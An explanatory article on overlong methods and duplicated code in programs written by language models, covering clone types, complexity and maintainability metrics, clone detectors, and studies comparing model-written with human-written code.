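# Code quality problems in LLM-generated programs: overlong methods, code duplication and what benchmarks miss

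## What are overlong methods and duplicated code, and why do programmers avoid them?

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs from a description in ordinary English, but a working program can still be hard to read and change. Two common reasons are overlong methods and duplicated code. A method, also called a function, is a named block of code that other parts of a program can call. Code is duplicated when the same logic appears in several places but could appear in one.

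A unit test runs one piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with unit tests. Researchers score a model by the share of tasks it gets right. A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands over many steps.

Programmers call an overlong method or a repeated passage a "code smell", meaning a structural feature of working code that suggests it will be hard to understand or change. A smell need not be a bug. Kent Beck coined the term, and Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring* made it popular (Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). *Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026) describes the smell Fowler named Long Method as a method that is excessively long "or takes on too many responsibilities", so a fairly short method can qualify. A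 repeated passage is also called a code clone.

### One report, written twice

Here is a small Python program that reports on a shop's orders. Any order of $100 or more gets 10% off.

```python
def order_report(orders):
    lines = []
    for order in orders:              # one line per customer
        total = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
        if total >= 100:
            total = total * 0.9
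        lines.append(f"{order['customer']}: {total:.2f}")
    revenue = 0
    for order in orders:              # money taken in all
        total = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
        if total >= 100:
            total = total * 0.9
        revenue = revenue + total
    lines.append(f"Revenue: {revenue:.2f}")
    largest = 0
    for order in orders:              # biggest single order
        amount = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
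        if amount >= 100:
            amount = amount * 0.9
        largest = max(largest, amount)
    lines.append(f"Largest order: {largest:.2f}")
    return lines
```

At 22 lines this is not long by most standards, but it does three jobs and works out the discount afresh for each. The same report can keep the discount rule in a helper, a small method that the main one calls:

```python
def order_total(order):
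    total = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total

def order_report(orders):
    lines = [f"{order['customer']}: {order_total(order):.2f}" for order in orders]
    revenue = sum(order_total(order) for order in orders)
    largest = max((order_total(order) for order in orders), default=0)
    lines.append(f"Revenue: {revenue:.2f}")
    lines.append(f"Largest order: {largest:.2f}")
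    return lines
```

Suppose the shop's unit test uses two orders: three items at $50 for Ada and one item at $40 for Ben. Both programs pass, producing the expected $135 for Ada, $40 for Ben, revenue of $175 and largest order of $135.

Researchers classify clones by how much the copies differ. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, give the usual definitions of types 1 to 3. A type-1 clone is an exact copy apart from spacing and comments, like the discount calculation in the customer loop and its copy in the revenue loop. In a type-2 clone only names differ, as where the last loop has `amount` and the others have `total`. A type-3 clone has added, removed or changed statements, as when one copy of the discount rule has an extra line for postage. Type 4 covers code that does the same job with different text, such as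 a hand-written loop that adds up a list in a program that elsewhere calls Python's built-in `sum`. A search for matching text will miss a type-4 clone. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, suspect that language models tend to produce type-4 clones, whereas people tend to copy and paste.

Now the shop adds a second tier, 20% off orders of $500 or more. In the helper version, the programmer edits `order_total`, and the change applies throughout the report. In the long version, the programmer has to make the edit in three places, but a search for `total = total * 0.9` finds only two of them because the last copy uses the name `amount`. If the programmer misses that copy and Cy places an order worth $600, the report lists the order at $480 and adds $480 to the revenue, but gives the largest order as $540. The old test still passes because Ada's and Ben's orders are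 both well below $500.

Rewriting the long version as the helper version is a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that leaves its behaviour alone. This refactoring is called Extract Method, and its reverse is Inline Method. Programmers often put such work off, and *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares the result to borrowing. First-draft code gets a product out sooner, as a loan would, and rewriting the code promptly repays the loan. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." Technical debt is now the standard name for the extra work created later by code that is quick to write but slow to maintain.

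### Do copies cause faults?

The example of Cy's order is invented. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence from real systems. It studied five programs already in use: three written in C# for the reinsurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a German life insurer, and Sysiphus, an open-source Java program. Each had between 197,000 and 495,000 lines. A detector found passages of at least ten statements (20 in Cobol) that matched except for names, constants and a few edits, and the researchers discarded the false matches by hand. They then showed each system's developers the groups whose copies differed. The developers judged whether each difference was deliberate and, if it was not, whether it was a fault. For the Cobol system, they rated only a sample.

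Of 1,427 groups of clones, 724 contained copies that differed. The differences were unintentional in 203 of these, and developers confirmed a fault in 107 of the 203, or about half. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 produced wrong behaviour that a user could see, and 46 were not visible to users, such as small memory leaks. In one pair from Sysiphus, one copy checks that a value exists before using it, but the other lacks the check and can crash.

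The count of 107 is probably low, because the researchers recorded every doubtful case as deliberate and harmless. The study is weaker evidence that cloned code has more faults than other code. Juergens and colleagues found 3.4 to 91.4 faults per thousand lines where copies differed, and argued that this exceeds the average. But they had no fault records for the five systems, so they compared their figures with a published range for software in general, 0.1 to 50 faults per thousand lines, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

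Stefan Wagner, one of the authors, studied the question again with other colleagues in the 2016 paper that supplied the definitions above. This time they counted only faults that had been reported and logged, in three Java systems at a German engineering firm. Ten of the 107 type-3 groups had such a fault. (The paper puts the share at 17%, but its own counts give 9%.) In one system, where the team gave clones no special attention, developers who changed a copy changed its siblings at the same time in 58% of cases, and a third of the type-3 groups had a logged fault. In the other two, developers changed the copies together in about 90% of cases, and only 5% and 3% of the groups were faulty. One of those teams had a tool that warned of duplicates, and the other routinely discussed changes before making them. Ten faulty groups are limited evidence, but like the story of the missed discount,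 they suggest that copies cause faults when the person changing one does not know about the others.

Other researchers have found less harm. Rahman, Bird and Devanbu studied four open-source projects and, according to Wagner and colleagues, found that most reported bugs did not involve clones. Bettenberg and colleagues judged that only 1–4% of inconsistent changes to clones introduced a fault. Clones can certainly cause bugs, but this evidence does not show that they are a leading source of bugs overall.

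### When copying is the better choice

Some programmers copy code on purpose and have good reasons. Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, catalogued eleven patterns of cloning in large programs. Linux developers, for example, copied the driver for one disk controller to make a driver for Atari hardware, then copied that one for Sun machines. Combining all three in one file would have meant retesting old devices that few people still had, and each machine's needs could change independently. Banks copy code so that an error in a modified copy stays in one system instead of reaching every program that depends on shared code. A programmer may also copy code before anyone can tell what the two pieces will have in common once both have matured.

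To see how often cloning is beneficial, the two authors drew random samples of clones from the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet, two from each program, and rated each clone. They report that "as many as 71%" of clones could be good for maintainability, but that is the highest of the four results. The other samples were rated 42%, 33% and 58% good, and the share rated harmful ranged from 14% to 57%. The authors acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

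Kapser and Godfrey's criteria are more useful than their percentages. They asked whether a change to one copy would have to reach the other, how complicated a shared version would be, and whether sharing would make the code harder to follow. The duplication in the order report is unjustified by all three criteria, since the three loops depend on one business rule and the helper takes five lines. Kapser and Godfrey also rated as harmful all twelve clones of two memory-allocation snippets that recur across Apache. Each snippet lacked a safety check that the other had. In their retrospective *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (2021), they still ask programmers to weigh intent, risk and possible safeguards before removing a clone.

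### How long is too long?

The evidence against long methods is of a different kind, and it is weaker for bugs. In *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes (2022) collected about 785,000 methods from 49 open-source projects. They excluded trivial and very recent methods and followed the remaining 520,874 through their first two years. In every project, longer methods tended to have more changes and more bug fixes. They recommend at most 24 lines, excluding blank lines and comments. Between methods within that limit and methods of 25 to 36 lines, the difference in the number of revisions was medium or large in about 90% of projects, but the difference in bug fixes was small or negligible in 96%. The bug-fix counts are also rough, because they identified fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in programmers' notes on each change.

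The 25-line figure comes from ordinary practice, not from anything special about that length. About 70% of the code in these projects is in methods of 24 lines or fewer.

A long method will have more bugs than a short one even if its code is no worse, because it has more lines in which something can go wrong. Counting bugs per line does not make the comparison fair. The blog post *Are short methods actually worse?* (2009) collects studies from 1984 to 1991 in which longer routines had fewer errors per line. One of them found 23% more errors per line in routines under 143 statements than in larger ones. An update to the post cites El Emam and colleagues, who showed in 2002 that such results are largely a mathematical artefact, because dividing faults by size and then plotting the result against size usually produces a falling curve.

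Programmers need to know whether 100 lines take less maintenance as one method or as five. Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to testing this. They looked for small methods that only one other method calls, treated each such group as a long method that someone had already split, and compared it with single methods of the same total length. The split groups needed less maintenance in 84 of 115 comparisons across 23 projects. Most of the differences were negligible, so splitting seems to reduce total maintenance slightly, rather than just spread it over more methods.

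Splitting a method makes the reader jump between the call and the helper. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they worked out what eight tiny programs would print. Extracting code into a well-named method cut the time spent on the relevant lines by 70% or more when the task was computing a factorial or finding the highest grade. But extraction slowed beginners down when the task was finding the area of a square, where the helper contained a single multiplication. Across the tasks that extraction made harder, the time rose by as much as 166.9%. Experienced programmers may well read differently.

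In *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification* (Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge, 2023), students were better at changing the more finely divided of two designs but tended to understand it less well. A later controlled experiment, *On the comprehensibility of functional decomposition*, compared single functions with the same code split into several functions and found no clear result. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, plausibly attribute this to comments in the single-function version. These described the blocks that became helper functions in the other version, so readers of both versions had the same explanations.

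Experts also disagree about how long a function should be. Robert Martin's *Clean Code* recommends making functions as small as possible, while Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* allows 100 to 200 lines for a complex algorithm. In *How Developers Extract Functions*, Braver and Feitelson merged the functions of a real Python library into one 208-line function and asked developers to divide it up. The 23 who sent back their code had each created between three and ten new functions, and no two had divided the code in the same way.

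## How are method length and duplication measured?

Static analysers, which check source code against rules without running it, have length limits that vary as much as the experts' opinions. Code Climate's *Default Analysis Configuration* limits a method to 25 lines. Clippy, a checker for the Rust language, has a default limit of 100, according to Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TOO_MANY_LINES*, and Datadog's *max function lines* rule for Python allows 200. The 22-line version of the order report is within all three limits.

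Other tools leave the limit to the user. *PyExamine* (Shivashankar and Martini, 2025) presents a smell detector for Python that reads its thresholds from a configuration file. The example file in Code Quality Analyzer's *Configuration*, part of the tool's documentation, sets a limit of 45 lines. The one in Code Quality Analyzer's *Tutorial* sets a limit of 20, which is low enough to flag the order report. Two studies that count long methods with PyExamine are therefore comparable only if they used the same limit. Radon, another Python tool, has no threshold for method length, but it grades code from A to F on cyclomatic complexity and from A to C on the Maintainability Index, both explained below.

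SonarQube, a widely used commercial analyser, has a length rule that may be off by default. In *Functions should not have too many lines of code Rule for Python*, lukehammer asked Sonar to extend the rule to Python. The company replied that it had just done so but had left the rule out of the default profile. A study that runs SonarQube on Python with default settings may therefore count no long methods. CodeScene, also commercial, combines length with other measures. Its *Code Health* describes a smell called Brain Method, which depends on a method's lines, branches, nesting and centrality.

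Researchers usually measure method length in source lines of code (SLOC), leaving out blank lines and comments. Layout still affects the count, because a programmer can spread one call over ten lines. Pylint, a Python checker, counts statements instead, with a default maximum of 50 according to Klocwork's *PY3.R0915*. *Does Python Smell Like Java?* (2017) uses a relative definition, calling a method long if its line count is an extreme outlier. This definition adapts to the code under study, but in a project full of long methods, few of them will count as outliers.

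### Branches and nesting

Two methods of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow, so analysers also count branches. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. The calculation treats the function as a graph, with a node for each block of statements and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

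E − N + 2

The helper `order_total` has three nodes: one computes and tests the total, one applies the discount, and one returns the result. The test leads either to the discount or straight to the return, and the discount leads to the return, so there are three edges and the complexity is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. OCLint's *Size* gives a quicker way to get the same answer, which is to count the decision points, such as `if`, `while` and `for`, and add one. The long order report has three loops and three `if` statements, so its complexity is 7.

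In the helper version, `order_report` has a complexity of 1 by this rule because it contains no `if`, `while` or `for` statement. But it loops through the orders three times, inside expressions such as `sum(order_total(order) for order in orders)`. Radon counts each one as a decision point and gives the method a complexity of 4. Rewriting a loop in this compact style can therefore improve the score in one tool and leave it unchanged in another.

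Cognitive complexity, which SonarSource introduced in 2017, is meant to measure how hard code is to read. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one for each level of nesting around that break. In the long order report, each loop adds one point and the `if` inside it adds two, for a total of nine. In `order_total`, the `if` is not nested, so it adds only one.

There is some evidence that cognitive complexity reflects how hard code is to understand. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code. In the meta-analysis, cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

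### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines length and complexity in one score, with higher values meaning code that should be easier to maintain. *A Study of Maintainability in Evolving Open-Source Software* (2020) dates the formula to 1992. Its usual form is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(L)

where C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and V is the Halstead volume, a measure of how much text the code contains. If a passage has N operators and operands in all, of which n are different, its volume is N log₂(n). The line `total = total * 0.9` has five (`total`, `=`, `total`, `*` and `0.9`), of which four are different, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10.

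Tools use different versions of the formula, and many rescale the result to 0–100. *MoTCoder* (2023), which uses Radon to score programs, gives a version with base-2 logarithms and a bonus for comments, so a model could change its score just by commenting more. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same version.

The weights in the maintainability index matter more than the differences between its versions. Halving the number of lines adds 16.2 × ln(2), or about 11 points on the original scale, while removing a decision point adds 0.23. Halving a function's length therefore improves the score as much as removing about 49 decision points.

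This strongly affects comparisons between people and language models. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions from open-source Python, Java and C projects with versions that three language models wrote from each function's description. The models' functions were about half as long on average, and their average Maintainability Index was 7 to 10 points higher on the 100-point scale.

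The formula almost guarantees that result. Given the study's average Python figures for length, volume and complexity, it predicts a gap of about 9 points, and the actual gap was 7.9. Length accounts for about 70% of the predicted gap and complexity for about 2%. Improta and colleagues also don't treat the higher scores as a sign of better code. They suspect that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases.

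### Finding clones

Before a tool can measure duplication, it needs a rule for which passages match. The main approaches compare tokens, syntax trees or embeddings.

A token is a basic unit of code such as a name, a number or a symbol. CCFinder, a research tool from 2002, and jscpd, a newer open-source one, both compare tokens, in four steps:

1. The tool splits the program into tokens, usually discarding spacing and comments. `total = total * 0.9` becomes five tokens.
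2. CCFinder replaces names and constants with placeholders, which makes that line identical to `amount = amount * 0.9`. jscpd normally keeps the names.
3. The tool searches for repeated sequences. CCFinder builds a suffix tree, an index of the token sequence that makes every repeat easy to find. jscpd calculates a numerical fingerprint for each run of tokens and looks for runs with the same fingerprint.
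4. The tool discards matches below a minimum length.

Both tools find type-1 clones, and CCFinder also finds type-2 clones. If a type-3 clone has an extra line in the middle, token matching finds two shorter clones, or none if both pieces are shorter than the minimum length.

The minimum match length can determine whether a tool finds any duplication. The exact copies in the order report are four lines long and contain 26 tokens. By default jscpd ignores matches shorter than five lines or 50 tokens, so it would find no duplication there, even though the program repeats its one business rule three times. CodeScene lets users set both a minimum length and a minimum percentage of similarity. It also looks for duplicated logic that programmers change together, which is close to Kapser and Godfrey's test of whether a change to one copy must also be made to the other.

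A syntax tree represents the structure of code. An `if` statement, for example, is a node with its condition and its body beneath it. A tree-based detector gives each subtree a rough fingerprint that ignores names, then compares the subtrees with matching fingerprints node by node. A common similarity score is

2S / (2S + L + R)

where S is the number of nodes the two subtrees share, and L and R are the numbers that appear in only one of them. If a programmer copies a passage of 20 nodes and adds a statement of four nodes to the copy, the score is 40/44, or 0.91. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 would still report a clone. Syntax trees can therefore find types 1 to 3, but not type 4, because a hand-written loop and a call to `sum` have differently shaped trees. PyExamine parses code into syntax trees, and Code Quality Analyzer's *Code Smell Detection* lists duplicate blocks both within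 a file and across files among the smells it reports.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a piece of code. The network is trained to produce similar lists for code with similar purposes. The detector treats each list as a direction in space and reports the pairs with a small enough angle between them. Embeddings can match a loop that adds up numbers with a call to `sum`, so they can find type-4 clones as well as the other types.

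Embedding comparisons also produce false matches. A function that takes 10% off an order and one that adds a 10% surcharge have nearly the same words, so the angle between their embeddings can be small even though they behave differently. A detector that computes one embedding per function would also miss duplication within a long method, such as the three copies of the discount rule in the long order report.

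The table shows the main measures for both versions of the order report. A passage counts as cloned if at least four consecutive lines match, and cyclomatic complexity is measured here simply by counting `if`, `while` and `for` statements.

| Measure | Long version | Helper version |
|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 22 | 12 |
| SLOC of the longest method | 22 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of each method | 7 | 2 and 1 |
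| Lines in exact clones | 8 (36%) | 0 |
| Lines in clones, ignoring names | 14 (64%) | 0 |

The last figure for the long version includes the lines `revenue = 0` and `largest = 0`, which match when the detector ignores names. The share of duplicated lines in the same 22-line program can be 0%, 36% or 64%, depending on the detector and its settings.

### Dividing by size

A longer program has more room for smells, so researchers often divide the number of smells by the size of the program. The choice of divisor can decide which program comes out best. Suppose three models write the same tool:

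| Program | Lines | Functions | Smells | Smells per 1,000 lines | Smells per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 400 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 250 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0.3 |

Program A has the fewest smells, B has the fewest per line and C has the fewest per function.

Shorter functions can have fewer warnings each but more warnings per line. In the Java part of their study, Improta and colleagues ran the analyser PMD on 221,795 human functions and on ChatGPT's versions of them. The human code had 202,129 warnings, or 0.91 per function, which is about 25% more than ChatGPT's 161,056, or 0.73 per function. But the human functions averaged 14.1 lines and ChatGPT's averaged 9.0, so ChatGPT's code had about 81 warnings per thousand lines, about 25% more than the human code's 65.

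Each divisor can make a program look better than it is. If program B gained 400 useless lines with no smells, its rate per thousand lines would halve. Copied code also adds lines, which makes every other smell look rarer. Splitting functions lowers the rate per function, whether or not the split makes sense. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) counts smells per solution, which is the fairest basis when two programs do the same job. It is misleading if one program is shorter only because it does less, as Improta and colleagues suspect of their models' functions.

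Zhu and colleagues object that totals of SonarQube issues mix structural smells with trivial issues such as missing documentation. Language models are good at following formatting rules, so a low total may mainly reflect tidy formatting.

Averages can also hide poor code in large files. CodeScene gives the example of a 5,000-line file with a health score of 2 out of 10 and two files of 100 and 10 lines that both score 10. The plain average is 7.3, which looks healthy, but weighting each file by its length lowers it to about 2.2. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, addresses a similar problem by measuring the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complex functions.

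### Do the metrics predict anything besides size?

Improta and colleagues also tested whether complexity metrics predict how many warnings analysers will give for a piece of code. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two quantities are unrelated. For human-written Java, the number of lines alone correlated more strongly with the number of warnings (0.55) than did cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume (each about 0.49) or the Maintainability Index (−0.51).

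The researchers then controlled for the number of lines, in effect comparing code of similar length. The correlations shrank to 0.13 for cyclomatic complexity, 0.15 for nesting depth, 0.05 for volume and −0.01 for the Maintainability Index. They shrank similarly for human-written code in Python and C. For security warnings, no metric had a correlation stronger than 0.21, positive or negative, in any language, whether a human or an LLM wrote the code.

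Some of the stronger remaining correlations were in the opposite of the expected direction. Python functions generated by DeepSeek-Coder, one of the three models, tended to have more design warnings when their volume was lower (a correlation of −0.45). The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to produce simple but pointless classes.

This test used analyser warnings as its outcome, not bugs or maintenance hours. That choice favoured the complexity metrics, because PMD has rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and these two rules produced about 14% of the warnings on human Java code. The metrics still added little beyond a line count. This is a reason to doubt elaborate formulas, but it does not show that length is harmless, because controlling for length removes its effect.

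*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) found a similar pattern in applications that use language models, where 42 of 52 candidate metrics added no signal beyond code size. Most of the other 10 counted the distinct things a program involves, which can vary independently of its length.

A more direct way to test maintainability is to try changing the program. In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) had various AI systems solve programming problems. They then altered the requirements, for instance by adding a feature or changing the input format, and had a language model update each solution. They measured success as the share of altered problems for which at least one of five updates passed the tests.

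One of the systems was MapCoder, in which several agents work together. The table compares it with GPT-4o-mini, the model it runs on, used on its own. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-4o-mini first and MapCoder second.

| Problem set | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 63.3 → 67.8 | 5.10 → 5.98 | 35.5% → 30.5% |
| CodeContests | 57.8 → 66.1 | 6.06 → 7.32 | 24.2% → 25.0% |
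| xCodeEval | 56.1 → 63.6 | 6.44 → 8.15 | 23.4% → 15.6% |

On all three sets, MapCoder's code was more maintainable according to the Maintainability Index but less maintainable according to cyclomatic complexity. The two measures can disagree because the index gives complexity little weight. The extra complexity on CodeContests lowers the index by only 0.3 points on the original scale, which a small reduction in length can easily outweigh.

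Cyclomatic complexity was the better guide on APPS and xCodeEval, where success fell, but it is not reliable either. When Wang and colleagues prompted another model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason step by step before writing its xCodeEval solutions, average complexity rose from 7.03 to 11.6, but the success rate after the solutions were updated rose only from 21.9% to 22.7%. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of maintainability, because a solution that was wrong to begin with is harder to update correctly.

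## Do language models write longer methods than people?

Some models write longer methods than people on some tasks. When the task is one small function, most studies find that models write less code than people. On contest problems and whole programs, several models have put too much into a single method or class. But few studies measure method length directly, and the studies compare models with very different kinds of human programmer.

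### Contest problems

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They drew 90 problems at random from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had five models solve each one in Python. They also took one human solution to each problem, known to be correct, and ran PyExamine on all the code.

Each model solved the problems twice. The first prompt asked only for a Python solution. The second, which the researchers call "few-shot", also gave the model a role, rules for the output and a template to fill in. The table shows how many long methods PyExamine found. The number after most names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

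| Who wrote the 90 solutions | Long methods, plain prompt | Long methods, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| People | 1 | (no prompt) |

In the human code, PyExamine found four cases of a smell called Temporal Field, in which a class stores a value that only some of its methods use. It found none in the models' code. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people keep methods short but are careless about where they store data, while models store data properly but often fail to split a long procedure into helpers.

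The total smell counts differ less than the long-method counts. Two of PyExamine's smell checks were unreliable on this kind of code, and one of them flagged ordinary use of Python's built-in `range`. Excluding both, the human solutions had 7 smells, Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 8 and Qwen Coder 480B's had 14.

All these counts are small. If each long method were equally likely to come from the model or the human programmers, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would come up less than 1% of the time, so Qwen Coder 480B's excess is probably real. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would come up about 22% of the time, so the plain-prompt result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence. The changes from one prompt to the other could easily be chance too.

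The human count may also be low because people often write contest solutions as plain scripts with no functions. A script like that could run to 100 lines and still have no long methods, however poorly structured it was. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a similar collection, a nine-line script that reads the input, loops and prints the answer. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of their 90 human solutions were scripts.

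The comparison is also uneven because it includes only working human solutions but both working and failed model solutions. When the researchers read the failed solutions, they found that those from larger models were especially prone to long methods, because the models kept adding logic for unusual cases. Some of the excess therefore comes from programs that didn't work.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that structured prompting does not shorten methods, but their structured prompt is a poor test of this. Despite its name, it contains no solved examples. It includes an instruction to put the core logic inside a single method called `solution`, which will tend to produce one long method. It has no instruction to keep methods short, and the researchers suggest that a model may need an explicit limit, such as 20 lines.

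### Why other studies find shorter code

Much of the conflict comes from the size of the task. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 and compared their correct programs with the benchmarks' reference solutions. The models' code was typically shorter but slightly more complex. The comparison covers HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python problems whose reference solutions average 11 lines. Problems that small leave little room for a long method, whether a person or a model writes the code.

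Keeping only correct programs also removes the cases where long methods are most likely. On the hardest contest problems that Dou and colleagues used, the reference solutions averaged 34 lines, and the models solved an average of 9% of the problems. The models' longest attempts may well have been among the failures.

Code can be both shorter and more complex because Python lets a programmer pack a loop and a condition into one line, as in the helper version of the order report. One of the seven models, Claude 3, wrote code that was both shorter and less complex than the reference solutions. Dou and colleagues think it did so by calling library functions instead of writing the logic itself.

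*code_transformed* (2025) similarly reports that every model it tested wrote more complex Python than people did, but that the models' code tended to score as easier to maintain. A score that favours short code, such as the Maintainability Index, would produce this pattern.

Some studies measure the length of whole solutions instead of individual methods, and the two measures can give opposite answers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) compared human and model solutions to the same programming puzzles, found 8,725 model solutions under 30 lines against 4,135 human ones, and concluded that models are more concise. But if a model solves a puzzle in one 25-line method and a person solves it in five 12-line methods, the model's program is less than half as long even though its longest method is about twice as long.

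Improta and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring individual functions. The models' functions were still shorter than people's, though perhaps partly because they lacked error handling.

#### Smell counts that leave out length

Other studies that seem relevant barely measure method length. Santa Molison and colleagues had GPT-4o solve problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises, interview questions and contest problems, and checked its code and the human solutions with SonarQube. Their conclusion, which Zhu and colleagues dispute, was that the model's code generally had fewer bugs and smells than the human solutions and took less effort to fix.

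They ran SonarQube with its default rules, which may not have included the length rule for Python, so code that scored well could still contain many long methods. The "critical" issue in the nine-line human script was an unnecessary import.

Even on the smells that SonarQube did count, GPT-4o's code was not consistently better than the human solutions. With a plain prompt, the odds of a code smell in GPT-4o's code were 3.57 times those in the human solutions on introductory problems, 1.3 times on interview questions and 0.67 times on contest problems. Only the difference on introductory problems was statistically significant.

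Santa Molison and colleagues got cleaner code in two other ways, but both make the comparison with people harder to interpret. In one, they included human solutions to the same problem in the prompt, so the model could have copied their structure. In the other, they trained GPT-4o further on 240 of the problems and their solutions. The retrained model's code had the fewest smells, but when the researchers ran a sample of 15 programs from each version, only 7 from the retrained model worked, compared with 8 from the plain prompt and 13 from the prompt with human solutions.

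Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, reached the opposite conclusion, also with little evidence about length. They gave 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, to four models released between 2021 and 2023. The reference solutions averaged 19.4 smells each, while the models' averages ranged from 27.6 for Falcon to 35.8 for Codex.

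Indentation accounts for 78% of the difference in total smells. The models' solutions averaged 20.7 indentation warnings each, against 11.1 for the reference solutions. A formatting tool can fix these automatically. The tools that produced the warnings also checked for long methods, but almost every warning in the relevant category was about lines that were too wide. Long methods can account for at most slightly more than one warning per thousand solutions.

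The tasks were probably too simple to produce long methods. The most complex reference solution had a cyclomatic complexity of 6, lower than that of the long order report. Within this narrow range, both human and model code had more smells when the task was harder. According to the abstract, the models' excess over people also grew with difficulty, but there was no clear link in the detailed analysis. In the results by topic, the models did worst on exercises about hiding a class's data from other code. These results are difficult to use because the reference solutions average fewer than 7 smells in every topic, which does not fit with an overall average of 19.4.

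#### Which people?

The human-written code in these comparisons varies as much as the tools do. Contest entrants write code to pass a set of tests and rarely return to it. Textbook authors write code to teach, and Paul and colleagues used Stack Overflow answers that other programmers had rated highly. A model probably won't compare equally well with all of them.

People's code can also be short because it is unfinished. In an experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), participants with a language model's help wrote longer and more complex programs than those without it. The assisted programs had an average Maintainability Index of 76.1, compared with 86.0 for the unassisted ones, but they were significantly more likely to run.

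### Whole programs

Long methods matter most in programs that people have to maintain, which are much larger than contest solutions. In their second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. Running on Qwen Coder 480B, it built two arcade games, a flashcard app, a personal finance tool and the back end of an online bookstore. The researchers wrote four prompts per application, each asking for more than the last. For one game, the first prompt asked only for a basic version, and the fourth also asked for rising difficulty, a level menu, and coins to spend on new characters' outfits.

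The most common code smells in the resulting programs were methods with too many branches, and classes that could trigger too many other methods. Long Method was no longer among them. Related features were also scattered across files that depended heavily on each other. Zhu and colleagues call this a shift from bloated methods to poor overall design.

The prompts may have caused part of the shift from long methods to scattered files. The first experiment's template asked for the core logic in one method. In trial runs of the agent experiment, the agents often produced a single script or one huge class, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to require separate objects and files. That experiment also had no human-written versions of the five applications, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better.

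Zhu and colleagues put most weight on the rank correlation between a program's total lines and its number of architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other. Across the 20 programs, this correlation was 0.94. They describe it as a law that quality falls as the volume of code grows.

Some of the correlation is inevitable, because a larger program has more places for smells. Suppose every program had one architectural smell per 500 lines. Programs of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 lines would have 2, 4 and 8 smells, so the correlation would be 1 even though the largest program was no worse per line than the smallest. To show that quality declines with size, the researchers would need to find more smells per line in larger programs, but they analysed only totals. For smells within methods, such as too many branches, the correlation with total lines was lower,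 at 0.53.

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ten larger web, mobile and utility applications, averaging 16,965 lines. One of the researchers built them with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researcher planned each application with the agent, had it add one feature at a time, tested the result and reported problems, but wrote none of the code by hand. The finished applications met 91% of their requirements on average.

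CodeScene found 171 overlong methods in the ten applications. They also averaged 171 lines each, so together they contained about 29,000 lines, roughly a sixth of all the code. One 206-line method in a shop's till system checked the user's identity, validated the transaction, looked up discounts and prepared the results, and it included 19 logging statements. CodeScene also found 377 methods with high cyclomatic complexity, with an average of about 17.

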